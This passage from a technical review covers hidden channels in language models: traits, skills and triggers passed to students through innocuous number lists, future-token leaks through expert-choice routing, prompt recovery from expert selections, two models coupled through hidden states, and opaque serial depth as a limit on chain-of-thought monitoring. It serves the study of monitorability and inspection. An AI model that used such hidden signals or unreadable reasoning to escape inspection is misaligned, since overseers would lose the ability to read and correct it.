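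LoRA is therefore not necessary, but Nief and colleagues' second finding, that the trait's expression depends on context, still stands. Qwen's default system prompt gives the model's name. Students trained with this prompt named the wolf about 50% of the time when the prompt was present and 13% when it was absent, compared with 9% for the original model. Feng and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing, so they did not test this effect. An inspector who tests a student in a different context from the one used in training could easily miss the trait.

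### Skills and triggers

A favourite animal is a very small message. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether more complicated traits could cross. In every case the student was the same model as the teacher, and its training data had no visible connection with the task:

| What the teacher could do | Student's training data | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
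|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a random neural network's outputs (share of variation explained) | Word lists and general answers | 0.27 (best straight-line formula) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Count letters in a text | General answers | 27.3% (original model) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answer in French if the prompt has a female name | Number lists | 0% (male names) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Cheat at a computer chess game | Number lists | 10.9% (original model) | 58.3% | Nearly always |

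The first task is the most striking, because the original model could not do it at all and no instruction the researchers tried brought it close to the student's performance. The third shows that a student can learn a hidden condition in addition to a behaviour. The students fell well short of their teachers on every task, and Dubiński and colleagues present the results as proof that such transfer can happen, not as a measure of how often it happens in practice.

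The student learned more of the hidden signal when each example contained more information. For the random network, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. A student that saw only the words the teacher chose learned the format of the answers but none of the function. Students could learn the French rule from plain number lists, but it took 4.5 million lists to reach 17% at best, whereas 90,000 were enough with probabilities.

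These skills are also hard to explain as the effect of a single direction. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on the random-network task, and it did as well as the student on ordinary inputs. When they moved every input by half a unit, the vector's score fell from 0.39 to 0.11, while the student's fell only from 0.38 to 0.29. Letter counting did not transfer to a different model, Nemotron, which scored 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

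### What the receiver has that the inspector lacks

*G* can decode the maps because it learned the code together with *F*. The student can learn from the numbers because its initial weights respond to them much as the teacher's do. In both cases the receiver's parameters act as a key that someone who looks only at the map or the numbers doesn't have.

Neither signal is perfectly hidden in Cachin's sense. The generated maps differ visibly from real ones under enhanced contrast, and the teacher's numbers must differ statistically from an unbiased model's, or the student could not pick up the trait from them. Tang and colleagues found that artificial lists with the teacher's frequency of each number, but no other structure, kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia and only 5–36% in OLMo. An inspector with a large enough sample from the unbiased model could probably detect a difference. But almost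 any instruction might shift the numbers, so a difference alone would not reveal what the trait was.

Unlike a conventional key, which is secret, the receiving model may be available to an inspector. An inspector who has *G* can reveal the hidden photograph by running *G* on the map. With a language model, having the model read the output is not enough. Hadley and Gultepe gave the original model its teachers' number lists and found no trace of the animals in its hidden states. When the teacher's bias came from a steering vector, the changes that training on the lists would make to those states pointed towards the right animal, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama. The changes did not point to it when the bias came from an instruction.

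The inspector can also fine-tune a copy of the student on the data and examine its behavior. This requires testing for the right trait in the right context and training the copy the same way the real student will be trained. Feng and colleagues showed that the same lists can have almost no effect under one training method and a very large effect under another.

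## Mixture-of-experts models: the choice of expert as a message

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models. Some of their layers contain many separate subnetworks, called experts, and a small network called the router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets designers add parameters without adding much computation per token. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes a layer of the model Kimi K3 in which the router picks 16 of 896 experts for every token.

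The router's choices of expert are a channel between layers. Each choice is only a short list of expert numbers, but the router makes a new one for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer. An analyst can overlook this channel by studying only the experts, which look ideal for part-by-part inspection because each is a self-contained network that an analyst can run, label or remove.

### How routing works

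Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, give the usual formula. Let *u_t* be the hidden state of token *t* as it enters a layer with *N* experts. The router gives every expert a score, and the layer adds the outputs of the *K* highest-scoring experts to the hidden state:

$$s_{i,t} = G(u_t^\top e_i), \qquad h_t = u_t + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }K} s_{i,t}\,E_i(u_t)$$

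Here *e_i* is a list of numbers learned in training for expert *i*, and *G* turns the match between *u_t* and *e_i* into a score, for example between 0 and 1. *E_i*(*u_t*) is the expert's output, which gets more weight when the score is higher. The other experts do not run for that token.

This method is called token choice because each token goes to its own highest-scoring experts, regardless of where the other tokens go. Its drawback is uneven load. If too many tokens go to one expert, the machine running that expert delays the other machines, and experts that receive few tokens learn little.

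Expert choice, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, reverses the selection. Each expert takes a fixed number of tokens, the ones that score highest for it in the whole batch or chunk. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with six tokens and three experts. If each token goes to its highest-scoring expert, the experts get one, four and one tokens, whereas if each expert takes its two highest-scoring tokens, the load is always even.

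The scores form a table with a row for each token and a column for each expert. Token choice picks the highest scores in each token's row. Expert choice picks the highest scores in each expert's column, so it compares tokens across the whole chunk, including those that come later in the text.

### How many bits a choice can carry

There are "*n* choose *k*" ways to pick *k* experts out of *n* if their order does not matter, so one choice can carry at most

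$$\log_2 \binom{n}{k} \text{ bits}$$

For each token, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b picks 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. There are 35,960 possible sets of 4, so each choice can carry at most 15.1 bits, or about 363 bits per token across all layers. For Kimi K3, which picks 16 of 896 experts, the limit is about 112 bits per token in a single layer.

A layer reaches its limit only if the router uses every possible set of experts equally often, and the layers reach the total only if their choices are also independent. Counting the sets also can't show what the information is about. Under token choice, all of it comes from the token and the text before it, while under expert choice some can come from the text that follows.

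### How later tokens reach earlier ones

A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. The whole text is present during training, so designers have to keep information about later tokens away from earlier positions. Otherwise the model could get part of the answer without having to predict it. Expert choice lets information about later tokens reach earlier positions.

Suppose an expert takes two of the four tokens in a chunk. The first token scores 0.9, the second 0.5 and the fourth 0.1. If the third token is "river", with a score of 0.3, the expert takes the first and second tokens. If the third token is "bank", with a score of 0.7, the expert takes it instead of the second. The second token's hidden state therefore depends on the third token, which the model has to predict from that same hidden state. Training can strengthen this clue by adjusting the scores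 so that when the expert passes over a token, this reliably indicates what kind of token comes next.

Wang and colleagues calculated how much the experts' selections could carry in total. If each token gets *K* experts on average, each of the *N* experts takes a share *R* = *K*/*N* of the *T* tokens. One expert can do this in "*T* choose *RT*" ways. Because "*T* choose *m*" is always greater than ((*T* − *m*)/*m*)^*m*, the information per token in all the experts' selections is

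$$\frac{N}{T}\log_2\binom{T}{RT} \;>\; \frac{N}{T}\,RT\,\log_2\frac{T-RT}{RT} \;=\; K\log_2\frac{1-R}{R}$$

With 16 experts and an average of 2 per token, *R* is 1/8 and (1 − *R*)/*R* is 7. Each layer can then carry more than 2 × log₂ 7 ≈ 5.6 bits per token, and nine layers can carry more than 50. Wang and colleagues point out that this is enough to identify each token's successor, since their models had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and identifying one takes no more than 15 bits.

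The formula undercounts the possible selections, which for long texts amount to about 78 bits per token in the same model. But the actual leak is far smaller than even 50 bits, because whether a token gets a place depends mostly on its own score, which contains no information about future tokens.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, found a much tighter limit. An expert that takes its highest-scoring tokens is in effect applying a cutoff, so whether it takes a given token depends only on that token's score and the cutoff. Ties aside, later tokens can therefore influence earlier ones only through the cutoff, which is one number per expert. That number typically takes up 16 or 32 bits, so later tokens can pass back at most that many bits per expert, however long the chunk is.

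Sun and colleagues also proved that the selections could carry as much information as the original count allows if the cutoff had infinite precision. In their construction, each token's score falls in the middle of the range where the cutoff might still lie, so whether the token gets a place reveals one more bit of the cutoff. A real computer stores the cutoff in a limited number of bits, so there are soon no more to reveal.

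In the model with nine layers and 16 experts, 16-bit cutoffs can hold 2,304 bits in total. That is 0.28 bits per token in a chunk of 8,192 tokens and 4.5 bits per token in a chunk of 512. If training exploits the leak at all, the effect should be easiest to see with short chunks.

### Evidence that training used the leak

Wang and colleagues tested this by training a model with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They varied the size of the chunk in which each expert selected tokens, between 8,192 tokens (four training sequences) and 512 (a quarter of one). The loss was abnormally low, by about 10%, with chunks of 512 tokens, but showed no such drop with chunks of 2,048.

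Shuffling the tokens in a batch before dividing them into chunks made the drop in loss smaller. The experts still selected from 512 tokens at a time, but a token rarely competed with the ones that followed it in the text.

The abnormal drop in loss is evidence that the channel can carry information about the next token and that the network uses it, because a clue about the next token can lower the loss only if later parts of the network use it. Short chunks might have helped training in some other way, but the shuffled run makes this unlikely because its chunks were just as short.

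Shuffling also makes each chunk more varied, which could have affected learning. But Sun and colleagues found that expert choice generally does better when experts select from a larger and therefore more representative pool of tokens. More variety should have lowered the loss, if anything, but shuffling raised it. The most likely explanation is that the model had been using information about the next token from the experts' selections.

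It used only a little of the available capacity. Wang and colleagues' models with 1 and 3 billion parameters had losses of about 3 bits per token. If the 2-billion-parameter model had a similar loss, a 10% drop is about 0.3 bits per token. That is far below the 50 bits from counting selections, and well within the few bits that finite cutoffs might allow.

The clues are unavailable when the model generates text, because the later tokens do not exist yet. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) describes the result as a mismatch between training and use, in which the model has learned to rely on information it will not have.

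Sun and colleagues measured such a mismatch by training models with expert choice and testing them with fixed cutoffs estimated from earlier data. When experts had selected from about 2,000 tokens at a time, the loss was 2.874 in training and 2.910 in testing. With pools of about 512,000 tokens, the losses were 2.840 and 2.843. They attribute the larger gap with small pools to noise, because a small pool gives an unreliable estimate of where the cutoff should be. Some of the gap could also come from lost clues, but the comparison can't separate the two causes because switching to fixed cutoffs removes both the noise and the clues.

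### Why the usual check misses it

Developers can easily mistake a leak of this kind for progress. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *The Mask Is Not the Model* that information from later tokens lowers the loss developers use to choose between models, and that the problem may become apparent only when the model generates text freely.

Developers often check for such leaks by inspecting the attention mask, which is supposed to stop the attention mechanism from reading later tokens. This check can miss leaks in expert choice, because the information travels through the competition for places even when the mask is correct.

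Kim and colleagues planted 192 leaks outside the mask in eight public models, and inspecting the mask revealed none of them. Their test runs the model twice on texts that differ only in the last token, then compares the hidden states at every earlier position. Any difference means there is a leak, and the first layer where a difference appears is its source. The test located all 192 leaks. It also helped find a programming error in two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, that let information flow from later tokens to earlier ones.

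The same test would work for expert choice, although an auditor would need to try many pairs of texts, because changing one token may not displace any other. Finding out whether the model had learned to use the channel would still require an experiment like the one by Wang and colleagues.

### What current models do

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that expert choice has not replaced token choice in models that write one token after another, and Zhang and colleagues describe token choice as universal among such models. They recommend expert choice for diffusion language models, which start from a text full of blanks and fill it in over several passes. Information may flow in both directions in those models, so it does no harm if expert choice lets later tokens influence earlier ones.

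*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a partial exception to learned routing. In the first few layers, a fixed function of the token's identity determines which experts process it. This choice carries no information about the surrounding text, but it helps an observer identify the token.

Designers who use token choice still have to balance the load, and a careless method could reintroduce the leak. Wang and colleagues add an adjustable number to each expert's score during selection, lowering it for overloaded experts and raising it for underused ones. They update these numbers only from earlier batches, because the load in the current text would reveal something about later tokens.

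Sun and colleagues apply the same principle to expert choice. Their method compares each token with a running average of cutoffs from earlier batches, so no token competes with later ones. In this experiment, closing the channel barely affected the loss, with 2.844 for their method and 2.843 for expert choice with the largest pool.

Competition for limited expert capacity can also leak information between users whose requests share a batch, as Yona, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024).

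### Recovering text from the choices

Under token choice, the router's choices don't carry information about later tokens, but they still reveal a great deal about the current one. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, tried to reconstruct a text using only the list of experts that had processed each token. A company that hosts some of a model's experts for someone else might see such a list. An outsider might infer one from a machine's power use or performance counters, much as Lampson's spy program could read signals from a computer's speed.

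They ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text, in pieces of 32 tokens, and recorded which four experts the router chose for each token in each of the 24 layers. The record did not include the router's scores, the hidden states or the experts' outputs. They then trained two decoders to turn these records back into text and tested them on 10 million other tokens:

| Decoder | First guess correct | Correct token among first ten guesses |
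|---|---|---|
| Small network that sees one token's experts | 63.1% | 84.3% |
| Transformer that sees the experts for all 32 tokens | 91.2% | 94.8% |

The small network shows how much the expert choices for a single token reveal about that token. The transformer can also use ordinary patterns of language to fill gaps. And because the router works from hidden states that reflect the preceding text, the transformer can use any clues about a token that appear in the choices for later ones.

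Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the entropy of the choices in each layer, for a total of 206 bits. That is about 8.6 bits per layer out of a possible 15.1, so the router uses some sets of experts much more often than others. The total is an upper limit, because choices in different layers partly repeat each other, especially in the first seven. But identifying one of the model's 201,088 possible tokens takes only about 17.6 bits, so the choices have more than enough capacity to identify the token.

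Replacing a random fraction of the recorded experts with random ones, to simulate imperfect measurements, made the decoder less accurate but did not prevent reconstruction. The overlap between layers probably helps, since a decoder can often make up for a wrong entry in one layer with a correct one in another.

Nuriyev and Kulp achieved the high accuracy on passages of 32 tokens, and they expect longer ones to be more ambiguous. They worked with only one model family and did not test whether a decoder trained on one model would work on another. They used the expert choices from all 24 layers and did not measure accuracy with fewer, although a real observer might see the choices from only some layers. The attacker needs many examples of text paired with the experts it activates, and so needs access to the same model or a closely related one.

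### Who reads the message?

Nuriyev and Kulp built and trained a decoder outside the model to read the router's choices. Its success does not show that the experts coordinate through those choices. Nothing in the experiment suggests that gpt-oss-20b contains a similar decoder or would benefit from one.

Later layers have a much better source, the hidden state, which already reflects the token and its context. The router calculates its selection from that same hidden state, so under token choice the selection adds no information. Under expert choice it does, because it also depends on the scores of other tokens. The model in Wang and colleagues' experiment could therefore gain from reading the experts' selections, which held clues that it could not have got from the preceding text.

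Later layers might still use the choice of expert as a label. Suppose one expert handles most legal text and always adds a distinctive pattern to the hidden state. Later layers could learn during training to respond to that pattern instead of working out again whether the text is about law. To test for this, an experimenter could add the pattern to the hidden state of a token that had gone to other experts, and see whether the model began to treat the token as legal text. Sending the token to the legal expert would be less informative, because it would also change the computation performed on the token.

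### Labelling experts one at a time

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that most experts do not specialise in one subject, although the name "expert" suggests it and researchers have often tried to identify each expert's subject. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a hidden state into many features, each ideally standing for one recognisable thing. For every expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning.

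In a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, each expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average, and in the smaller model OLMoE they fell into 10.8. The features of an expert with a single subject would fall into one group, while features assigned at random would have covered about 16.6. An expert's features are therefore somewhat related, but much less than a single label would imply. One expert responded to C/C++ preprocessor directives as well as to spices and herbs. Another combined medical conditions with electronic components.

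Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for these odd combinations. Recipes and computer code seldom occur together, so one expert can handle both without much risk of confusing them. The pressure to balance the load also discourages experts from specializing. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router can use all the experts only by spreading each subject across many of them.

Lasy and colleagues mention work by other researchers that found experts with apparently clear roles. Some experts respond mainly to particular languages, and disabling a few experts reliably switches a model's refusals on or off. Lasy and colleagues reply that such results show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, not that it does nothing else. An expert that often processes Spanish may mostly process other things. Likewise, an inspector who found a "refusal expert" would know only one of its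 functions.

To write better labels, Lasy and colleagues had a language model describe each expert using up to 45 features. A second model then read the description and judged which of 100 passages had activated the expert, where the correct number was 15. The new labels were better than earlier ones but still unreliable. For gpt-oss-20b, they scored 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.30 for lists of the expert's most frequent tokens and 0.26 for always answering yes. In one version, the second model found 64% of the passages that had activated the expert, but more than half of the passages it picked had not.

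Even perfect labels for individual experts would miss much of the information in the router's choice. In gpt-oss-20b, the router picks each expert for one token in eight on average, so learning whether it picked a particular expert gives at most about 0.54 bits. The full set of four chosen experts can carry up to 15.1 bits.

Suppose one expert handles code and recipes, and another handles recipes and contracts. A token that goes to both probably comes from a recipe, which an analyst couldn't tell from either expert alone. Lasy and colleagues therefore suggest that the sets of experts that process a token, or the paths that tokens take through successive layers, may be easier to interpret than individual experts. Each layer has 35,960 possible sets, so an analyst would have to concentrate on the common ones.

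A difference in route also need not make any difference to the result. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, prove this with a short construction. Take two routes that share all but one of their experts, and call the two that differ *a* and *b*. Suppose the shared experts have the same weights *g_i* on both routes, *a* and *b* have equal weights *g*, and *a* and *b* happen to produce the same output for the current hidden state *u*. Then

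$$\sum_{i \in \text{shared}} g_i E_i(u) + g\,E_a(u) \;=\; \sum_{i \in \text{shared}} g_i E_i(u) + g\,E_b(u)$$

Both routes produce the same layer output and, if the rest of the computation is the same, the same next-token probabilities. Trained experts will seldom meet these strict conditions exactly, but the example shows that an inspector can't always work out the route from the model's output, or assume that a different route means different behaviour. Even if expert *a* were labelled "recipes" and expert *b* "contracts", the two would be interchangeable for this token.

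The two routes would not be interchangeable for further training, because an expert that did not run for a token learns nothing directly from it. The first route would change *a* and the second would change *b*. Jin and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. The software that generates the answers sometimes routes a token differently from the software that trains the model on them. The researchers discarded the roughly 8% of answers with the greatest routing mismatch, in addition to applying a standard correction based on token probabilities. In one training arrangement, this raised the model's average peak score on two mathematics competitions by 5.5 percentage points compared with the standard correction alone. The routes evidently contained information relevant to training that the correction did not capture. Two copies of a model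 that currently give identical answers could therefore diverge under further training because of routing differences that no test of their answers would reveal.

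## Two models joined by a hidden state

A router's choice of experts in gpt-oss-20b carries at most about 15 bits per layer, but a hidden state passed from one model to another can carry thousands. Recent experiments have tested how much text one such vector can hold and whether two language models can cooperate through their hidden states.

### How much fits in one vector

Llama-3.2-1B, one of Meta's smaller language models, takes in each token as a vector of 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the vector can store 32,768 bits. The model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so picking one takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits. The number of arbitrary tokens that one vector can specify is therefore at most

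$$\frac{2{,}048 \times 16}{\log_2 128{,}256} \approx 1{,}931$$

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much of this room language models can use. They put one extra vector in front of a text and left the model's parameters unchanged. Then they adjusted the numbers in the vector, in up to 5,000 steps, to make the model predict each token of that text from the vector and the tokens before it. They counted a length as within the model's capacity if the model got more than 99% of the tokens right. The results, in tokens, included these:

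| Model | Numbers in the vector | Theoretical limit | Text from books | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,098 | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 1,931 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 3,862 | 1,568 | 792 |

The first two models have vectors of the same size, but the newer one recovered about three times as much text from books. How much a vector can convey in practice therefore depends heavily on the model that reads it.

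It also depends on how predictable the text is. A language model can predict many words of ordinary prose from the preceding words, so the vector has to supply only the rest. Kuratov and colleagues measured each model's total uncertainty about a text in bits and found a threshold for each model. The model recovered texts below the threshold perfectly, and for texts above it, the vector removed a roughly constant amount of uncertainty. For Llama-3.1-8B, that amount was about 4,870 bits for books and 4,540 for random words, although the model could recover twice as many tokens from books. Stories published after October 2024, which could not have been in the models' training data, gave almost the same results as the books.

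The gap from the theoretical limit is therefore wider in bits than in tokens. Llama-3.1-8B recovered 1,568 of a possible 3,862 tokens, or 41%, but the vector supplied only about 7% of the 65,536 bits it could hold. The rest of the information needed to recover the tokens came from the model's knowledge of English.

Even that 7% measures the available capacity, not how much of it models ordinarily use. Kuratov and colleagues optimised a separate vector for every text, which took up to 20 minutes for the larger models and longer texts. Encoders that must compress any text they are given typically fit no more than about ten tokens into each vector without loss. The figures also assume that the vector arrives unchanged, and noise would lower them.

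The vectors are hard to read by inspection alone. When Kuratov and colleagues searched for the same text's vector from different random starting points, the results were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Blending two vectors for the same text produced errors. But anyone who has the receiving model can run it to recover the content, as with CycleGAN's maps.

### Coupling two frozen models

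In *The Bicameral Model*, Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026) connected two language models through their hidden states while both were generating text. The primary model reads the question and writes the answer. The auxiliary model can use a tool, such as a calculator, but never sees the text of the question. Both models' parameters stay frozen, and in the main version training adjusts only a small interface between them.

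The two models write in step, one token each at a time:

1. Both models run their early layers.
2. The interface reads the primary's hidden state at a chosen layer, translates it, and mixes the translation into the auxiliary's hidden state.
3. Both models run their middle layers.
4. The interface reads the auxiliary's hidden state and mixes a translation of it into the primary's.
5. Both models run their remaining layers and produce a token.

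In step 2, the auxiliary's hidden state *h_a* changes as follows:

$$h_a \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h_a + \gamma\,f(h_p), \qquad \gamma = \sigma\big(g(h_a)\big)$$

Here *h_p* is the primary's hidden state, *f* is the small network that translates it, and γ is a gate between 0 and 1. At 0 the auxiliary runs as if it were alone, and at 1 the translation replaces its hidden state. Another small network, *g*, computes γ from the auxiliary's own state, so the receiving model controls how much of the translation is mixed in. Step 4 works the same way in the other direction.

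If the question is "What is 4 × 3?", the auxiliary writes a calculator call, "calc(4\*3)", and the calculator adds "=12" to the auxiliary's text. The primary then writes "4 \* 3 equals 12", although the calculator's output never appeared in the primary's text.

The interface has 15.9 million parameters for two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, about 1.6% of the total, and 16.9 million for two copies of Qwen3-0.6B. A hidden state in the smaller pair has 896 numbers, so at 16 bits each the interface could carry up to 14,336 bits per token in each direction.

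Flamant and colleagues did not specify an encoding for the interface, but they trained it on examples of the right tool calls, placed after the primary model had processed the relevant numbers and before it needed the result. The experiment shows that a small interface can learn an encoding, but it does not show that two models would develop one without this guidance.

### What the coupling gained

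The logic puzzles in this comparison ask which person lives in which house, owns which pet and so on. For these, the auxiliary used Z3, a program that solves systems of constraints. The last column shows models that Flamant and colleagues trained to use the same tools through ordinary text, with about as many trainable parameters:

| Task | Primary alone | Coupled pair | Tool use through text |
|---|---|---|---|
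| Arithmetic | 37.7% | 95.7% | 98.4–100.0% |
| School word problems | 50.0% | 36.2% | 46.7–49.0% |
| Harder word problems | 13.4% | 15.0% | 31.1–32.4% |
| Logic puzzles | 37.5% | 64.7% | 29.3–31.6% |

Hidden states beat text only on the logic puzzles. A calculator call is short and text conveys it exactly, whereas a puzzle involves many constraints and a table of answers. In the text version, about a quarter of the puzzles ended without a solution from the solver, and the primary sometimes gave a wrong final answer after receiving a correct table. The coupling made the primary worse at the school word problems, which it could already solve fairly well.

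Flamant and colleagues checked whether the extra parameters alone could explain the gains. They trained the same interface but bypassed the auxiliary, sending the primary's signal through both translation networks and back into the primary. This version scored 7.5% on the logic puzzles and 48.2% on arithmetic, where the matching coupled pair scored 96.5%.

When they also took the calculator away, a pair trained with it fell to 29.2% on arithmetic, worse than the primary alone. Pairs trained from the start without a calculator reached 46.2%, about the same as the interface with no second model. The gains on arithmetic therefore came from the calculator's results crossing the channel. Flamant and colleagues leave open whether the channel could also convey a skill that one model has in its parameters and the other lacks.

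### What the two models exchanged

The gates show when information crosses. In the runs that Flamant and colleagues examined, the gate into the auxiliary opened when an amount first appeared and at words such as "total". The gate into the primary opened when the calculator returned a result, and again when the primary used that result later.

The tool calls reveal more about the content, because the auxiliary can get the numbers in a question only through the interface. In one experiment, the pair learned to multiply random numbers up to 10 million. Its accuracy peaked at 99.9%, while the primary alone got none right. Specifying two such numbers takes about 46 bits, so the auxiliary must have received roughly that much for each problem, or somewhat less if rounded numbers were close enough.

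More complicated content can cross too. Flamant and colleagues coupled two larger models and let the auxiliary run Python programs. One problem gave the first four terms of a sequence and a rule for continuing it, then asked for the sum of three later terms. The auxiliary wrote a correct program with the rule, the four starting values and the positions of the three terms. Those seven three-digit numbers alone amount to about 69 bits if all three-digit numbers are equally likely. But this example was a selected success. The pair scored 62.5% on a standard set of mathematics problems, while the primary alone scored 81.6% when it could reason at length first.

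These figures are minimums, and tiny compared with the 14,336 bits that could cross with every token in the smallest pair. Flamant and colleagues do not estimate how much else crossed. The tools let an inspector read part of the exchange, but the inspector would have had much less evidence if the auxiliary had contributed its own reasoning instead of a calculator's result.

The two models do not have to exchange information at every step. In one variant of the system, the interface switched off while the auxiliary wrote its calculator call and received the result. In one recorded run, the auxiliary worked alone for 28 steps, then passed on the answer when the interface switched back on. With the better of two training methods, the system scored 93.3% on a separate arithmetic test.

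### Measuring hidden computation by its depth

The auxiliary's calculator calls are at least written in text. Language models often write out their intermediate reasoning too, in a chain of thought that people can read and monitor. *Opaque serial depth* measures how much step-by-step computation a system can do between such readable points. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines it as the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through an interpretable point.

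They treat a computation as a graph in which each node performs a simple operation on one or two numbers. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so only the longest path counts. Their small example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

| Stage | Operations along the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Multiply by a weight (1), set negative results to zero (1) | 2 |
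| Second layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers in pairs (2), set negative results to zero (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers in pairs (2) | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

Making the network wider adds little to its depth. Summing eight numbers in pairs takes three rounds, one more than summing four, so doubling the width of both layers raises the depth from 9 to 11. Adding another layer of four units raises it from 9 to 13.

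Now suppose the network runs ten times, and each output becomes the next input. The longest path has 90 operations. If people can interpret the number that passes between runs, the opaque serial depth is still 9. If they can't, it could be as high as 90, even though only one number passes each time.

It might be lower than 90 because the definition uses the shallowest graph of reasonable size that computes the same result. Finding that graph is usually infeasible, so published estimates are upper limits.

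### Estimates for real models

When a model reasons in readable text, each new token ends one opaque chain of computation and starts another, so the opaque depth of the whole process is the depth of producing a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated this depth as 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers.

These numbers depend on what counts as one operation. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count any function of two 32-bit values as one operation, which reduces the figure for Gemma 3 1B to 1,954. By their rules, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. They expect depth to double only every three or four years if current trends in scaling continue.

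Estimates differ on whether mixture-of-experts models have less depth than ordinary ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that they probably do, since their example had a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But their example also had far fewer layers and processed a much shorter text. In later estimates for Gemma 4, a mixture-of-experts model had more depth (21,235) than a slightly larger ordinary one (13,750).

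Reasoning in hidden states can increase depth far more. The Coconut method feeds a model's final hidden state back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. Sheffield and colleagues point out that 1,000 such steps would multiply the depth by 1,000. That would give a model like Gemma 3 1B a depth of nearly 2 million. Looped models, which run their layers several times before producing each token, multiply the depth by the number of loops.

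The depth estimate can depend almost entirely on whether people can read what passes between steps. DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them in up to 48 passes, carrying forward both the draft and a vector for each position. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's depth at 608,016 if the states between passes are unreadable and 23,571 if they are readable. The lower figure is about 1.1 times the depth of the Gemma 4 model with the same basic architecture.

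To find out which figure applies, Engels and colleagues restricted each vector to information about the eight most likely tokens at its position. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. The tokens that it gave a substantial probability were mostly guesses at the final text at or near that position. Engels and colleagues conclude that DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transparency of a model that reasons in text, but warn that a different design or more training on outcomes could change this.

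Sheffield and colleagues still count DiffusionGemma as deep, because training did not tie its vectors to human language the way it ties ordinary tokens. They also doubt that methods for interpreting hidden states will keep up as models grow. An advantage of their rule is that developers can apply it before training a model, whereas the experiments by Engels and colleagues need a trained one.

The issue already affects leading models. Sheffield and colleagues report that the chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models. They think greater depth may have contributed, but the cause is unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

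### Many narrow messages or one wide one

The coupled pair in the Bicameral Model has a wide channel, but the channel adds little opaque serial depth. In the usual arrangement, a chain of operations can leave the primary, pass through some of the auxiliary's layers, and return to the primary at the same layer or a higher one. From there it can only move up through the remaining layers until it ends in a token. The opaque serial depth is therefore at most about twice that of one model, plus a little for the interface.

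A narrow channel can support a much longer chain if the system uses it many times. Sheffield and colleagues describe a method called abstract chain of thought, in which a model reasons in invented tokens that have no particular connection to human language. Suppose there are 1,024 of these tokens, so that each carries at most 10 bits, and each pass through the model has a depth of 1,954. Compare 1,000 such tokens with a single 2,048-number vector that joins two passes:

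| Channel | Total capacity | Longest opaque chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invented tokens, one after another | 10,000 bits | About 1,950,000 operations |
| One vector, used once | 32,768 bits | About 3,900 operations |

The vector gives the second pass more information to start from, but the second pass can still do only 1,954 operations in sequence. That is enough for many tasks, since a model can do a huge number of operations in parallel. But complexity theorists believe some problems need long chains of sequential operations, however much work happens in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions with uncertain results.

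Repeated use creates real depth only if the system can store enough information between passes. Suppose each pass received only the original question and the latest invented token. There would be 1,024 possible situations at each step. A computer could work out in parallel what every step would do in every situation, then combine the steps in pairs, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 steps. This would give the same answer with a much shallower graph. But a transformer can use all its earlier tokens, so after 1,000 steps it has a record of up to 10,000 bits, which has too many possible values to list.

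A wide channel doesn't guarantee depth either, even if the system uses it at every token. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, passes a hidden state from each token to the next. But Sheffield and colleagues find that its depth is only moderately greater than a comparable transformer's, because the mathematical form of its updates lets a computer combine them in parallel.

Sheffield and colleagues considered treating any sufficiently narrow channel as interpretable, which would make the measure easier to apply, but invented tokens would then count as readable even if nobody knew what they meant. Depth also does not distinguish one model that reasons in hidden states from a large group of models that exchange them. They therefore suggest also tracking the total computation done by any group of models that communicate through unreadable channels.

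## Networks divided by training or by analysis: what crosses the division

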